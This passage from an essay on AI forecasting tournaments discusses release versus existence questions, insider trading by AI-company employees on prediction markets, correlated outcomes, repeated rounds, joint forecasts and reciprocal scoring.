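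Delays show most clearly why questions have to distinguish building a model from releasing it. Suppose a company finishes a model planned for release in October, then shelves it because its own safety tests gave worrying results. A question on whether the company would release the model by the end of October would resolve No, while a question on whether such a model would exist by then would resolve Yes. Someone who doubted that the company could build the model would get the first question right for the wrong reason.

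Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone can buy it. Their example is a model that could help design dangerous pathogens, which is a concern as soon as it exists. Forecasting questions for people who work on such risks should therefore be about whether such a model exists. But outsiders can verify a release much more easily than an unreleased model's abilities. A workable compromise is to ask whether a named outside evaluator will publish a result by a certain date, although the laboratory still decides whether to give the evaluator access.

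A postponed release can also change many answers at once. If a contest counts only publicly available models, one company's decision in October to delay a model until the next year could lower the year-end record on every benchmark where that model would have led. Forecasters who misjudged the company's caution would lose points on all those questions for that one mistake.

### Employees who know the answer

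A blind challenge is fair only if nobody knows the outcome when forecasts freeze. Employees of AI companies can sometimes know all or most of it, and at least one seems to have traded on such knowledge. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting WIRED, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company did not name the person or describe the trades.

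Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, Gizmodo reports. The platform looked at factors such as account age, trading history and investment size. These factors can justify suspicion but don't prove insider trading, because some new accounts will win large bets by luck.

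The best documented case of alleged insider betting at an AI company concerns Google searches rather than AI milestones. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud over bets on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025. According to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, he allegedly used an internal tool to look up the answers weeks before Google published them. Google said the tool was available to all its employees. If benchmark results circulate as freely inside AI companies, hundreds of people might know the answer to a contest question before the public does.

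A little private knowledge can decide a contest. Suppose an entrant knows the answers to two of 12 questions, while everyone else assigns a 50% probability to each. Her Brier score on each of the two is 0.25 better than theirs, which improves her average by about 0.04. In some tournaments, less than 0.01 has separated first place from third.

Insiders can also affect other people's scores. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) describes traders on Discord who noticed Spagnuolo's account and encouraged others to copy its bets. Such trades push the market price towards the truth. If scorers use that price to judge how hard a question was, honest forecasters without the inside information will look worse.

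Organisers could exclude anyone who works for a company that a question concerns. But a ban is difficult to enforce, because contractors, outside evaluators, investors and friends of employees can also have inside information, and organisers of small contests cannot investigate entrants as prosecutors can. It seems more practical to have entrants disclose their employer and any early access to models, and to publish the ranking with and without those who had an advantage. This also relies on honesty, but it keeps informed forecasts available to readers who only want the most accurate aggregate.

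Freezing forecasts early probably limits the advantage of inside knowledge more than either rule does. In January, a researcher at a laboratory may know which models are in training, but she can't know the best score any company will have published by December. She may already know release dates that are a few weeks away, so a contest meant to measure skill would do better to leave out questions about them.

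### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

One reply to the shortage of tests is that organisers only need to know who forecast better, not how good each forecaster is in absolute terms. If everyone answers the same questions, no one faces harder ones than anyone else. Whether this also removes the luck that comes from one surprise affecting many questions depends on what the forecasters disagree about.

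Suppose Ana says 60% and Ben says 40% on each of 40 milestones, and each milestone has an even chance of happening. Ana's Brier score is better than Ben's by 0.20 on every milestone that happens and worse by 0.20 on every one that doesn't. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, so do these differences, and the comparison provides only about as much information as 4.5 independent questions. Which forecaster looks more skilled therefore depends on whether AI progress was fast or slow that year.

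Now suppose Ana gives the higher probability on 20 of the milestones and Ben on the other 20. In a fast year, Ana gains on her half and loses about as much on Ben's. The variance of the average difference becomes:

s² × (1 − r) / n

The effective sample size is 40 / 0.8, or 50, which is more than the number of questions. Pairing works extremely well when forecasters disagree about which capabilities will advance, but it doesn't help when they disagree about how fast AI as a whole will advance. Organisers could therefore ask more relative questions, such as which of two benchmarks will see the larger gain. However, governments and laboratories are most interested in disagreements about the overall pace, and independent tests of those would still be scarce.

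### Repeated rounds

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. Later users could give more weight to forecasters with good records. Their precedent is a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 under IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. It showed that systematic tracking can identify people who substantially outperform baselines.

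Running more rounds is the most direct remedy, because each round brings a new shared surprise, but it is slow. With the spread used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.02 in mean Brier score takes about 440 independent questions. If each round of 40 questions provides as much information as 4.5 independent questions, that would take about 97 rounds, or almost half a century at two rounds a year. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about eight years. For forecasters like Ana and Ben in the second example, who disagree in both directions, nine rounds would be enough to detect the smaller difference.

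These figures assume that the rounds are independent. Two-year rounds launched every six months would not be independent, because consecutive rounds would share 18 of their 24 months and most of the same surprises. In a decade, organisers could run 20 non-overlapping six-month rounds but only five two-year ones. The shorter rounds provide more tests, but they test a less useful skill, because many of the models that will set records within six months are already in training.

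Even two rounds can be informative if the errors are large. According to Sarma and colleagues, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark experiment, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. One year of large errors could be bad luck. A second year of errors in the same direction makes a persistent bias more likely, though two years is still a small sample.

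Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to use short-run accuracy to weight forecasts about the distant future. The XPT found no link between the two, which is a reason for doubt. They also concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, most of the research they recommend will come too late. Even so, a tournament costs little to run, and each round that organisers put off leaves forecasters with a shorter track record.

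### Questions with separate causes

Organisers could get more information from each round by choosing questions that depend on different things. If 40 questions fell into four unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between questions in the same group, they would be worth about 14 independent questions, compared with about 4.5 if all 40 were correlated at 0.2.

Scores on benchmarks with different subject labels can share a cause. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) studied 12 "physical AI" benchmarks, which are meant to test how well models understand the physical world. A model's score on a document-reading test predicted its overall standing on these benchmarks about as well as the physical benchmarks predicted one another. Roughly half of the agreement between the benchmarks came from general capability. Once the audit removed that part, many pairs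 that had seemed closely related no longer were.

An organiser could run the same kind of analysis before choosing questions, and keep benchmarks whose scores are only weakly correlated after controlling for general capability. The contest would then better test what forecasters know about particular skills. General capability would still affect the outcomes, though, so forecasters who misjudged the overall pace of progress would still do badly on most questions at once.

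The answers to questions about revenue, chip supply or regulation probably have more distinct causes than the answers to questions about AI capabilities. AI Digest's entrants underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern about technology in the same year. But success on such questions shows a different skill from forecasting capabilities. A contest that added them could reach 14 effective questions and still have only three or four about capabilities.

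### Full distributions

Asking forecasters for a whole probability distribution instead of a yes or no yields more information from each outcome, as it did in the Californian earthquake experiment. For AI forecasts, the gain depends on how much of the error is shared across questions.

An organiser who wants to know whether forecasters underestimate progress in general can measure how far each outcome fell from the median forecast, or just count how many outcomes were above it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, counting takes about 57% more questions to reach the same precision. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the gap almost disappears, because most of the uncertainty comes from a surprise they all share. Measuring 40 such errors gives the same precision as measuring 4.5 independent ones, and counting them gives the same precision as measuring about 4.2.

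Forecasts of how outcomes go together would deal with that surprise more directly. Under the log score, a forecast that two milestones, A and B, will both happen earns:

ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

Suppose a forecaster gives milestones A and B a 10% chance each, and both happen because of one new model. If the two forecasts are scored separately with the logarithmic score, she gets a total of −4.61. If she had also said that B would have an 80% chance if A happened, her joint forecast would score −2.53. She would still be penalised fully for failing to expect the model, but only slightly more for its second consequence. Scoring joint forecasts would therefore benefit forecasters who understand how AI capabilities depend on each other. However, 40 questions make 780 pairs, so an organiser would have to pick a few that matter.

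### Scoring forecasts that nobody can wait for

None of these remedies helps with a question about 2060. For such questions, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. If p is a forecaster's probability and m is the other group's median, her score could be:

Reciprocal score = (p − m)²

Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score, and organisers can pay prizes as soon as both groups have answered. The two groups must not communicate. The idea is that a forecaster who can't ask the others for their answer will expect them to have looked for the truth, so her best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at their median.

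Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions whose answers could be checked, people scored reciprocally were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. In a second study, two separate groups of skilled forecasters gave similar estimates of the effects of pandemic policies. The first result matters more because it compares forecasts with reality. It suggests the method gets people to make an effort, at least on questions where a skilled group is roughly right.

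The incentive fails when a forecaster thinks the other group is wrong. If she believes a milestone has a 60% chance but expects the others to say 10%, she should report 10%. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages unusual forecasts, including correct ones, and on AI progress the consensus has often been too low. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the mathematical Olympiad by the year it happened. Suppose the standard had been another group of superforecasters who also said 2.3%. A forecaster who agreed with them would have had a perfect reciprocal score of 0 and a Brier score of 0.95, where lower is better on both. One who said 60% would have had a reciprocal score of 0.33 and a Brier score of 0.16.

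Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it appears. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Two group medians whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.1 independent medians under the formula for effective sample size. Choosing groups with different backgrounds would lower the correlation, but it would also give forecasters more reason to predict how the other group thinks instead of the truth.

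Organisers could check for this by mixing in questions that resolve within two years, without telling forecasters which questions will be scored on outcomes. People who did well on the reciprocal questions and badly on the others would have shown that they could predict other forecasters' answers but not outcomes. Organisers can't run this check on the distant questions until those questions resolve.
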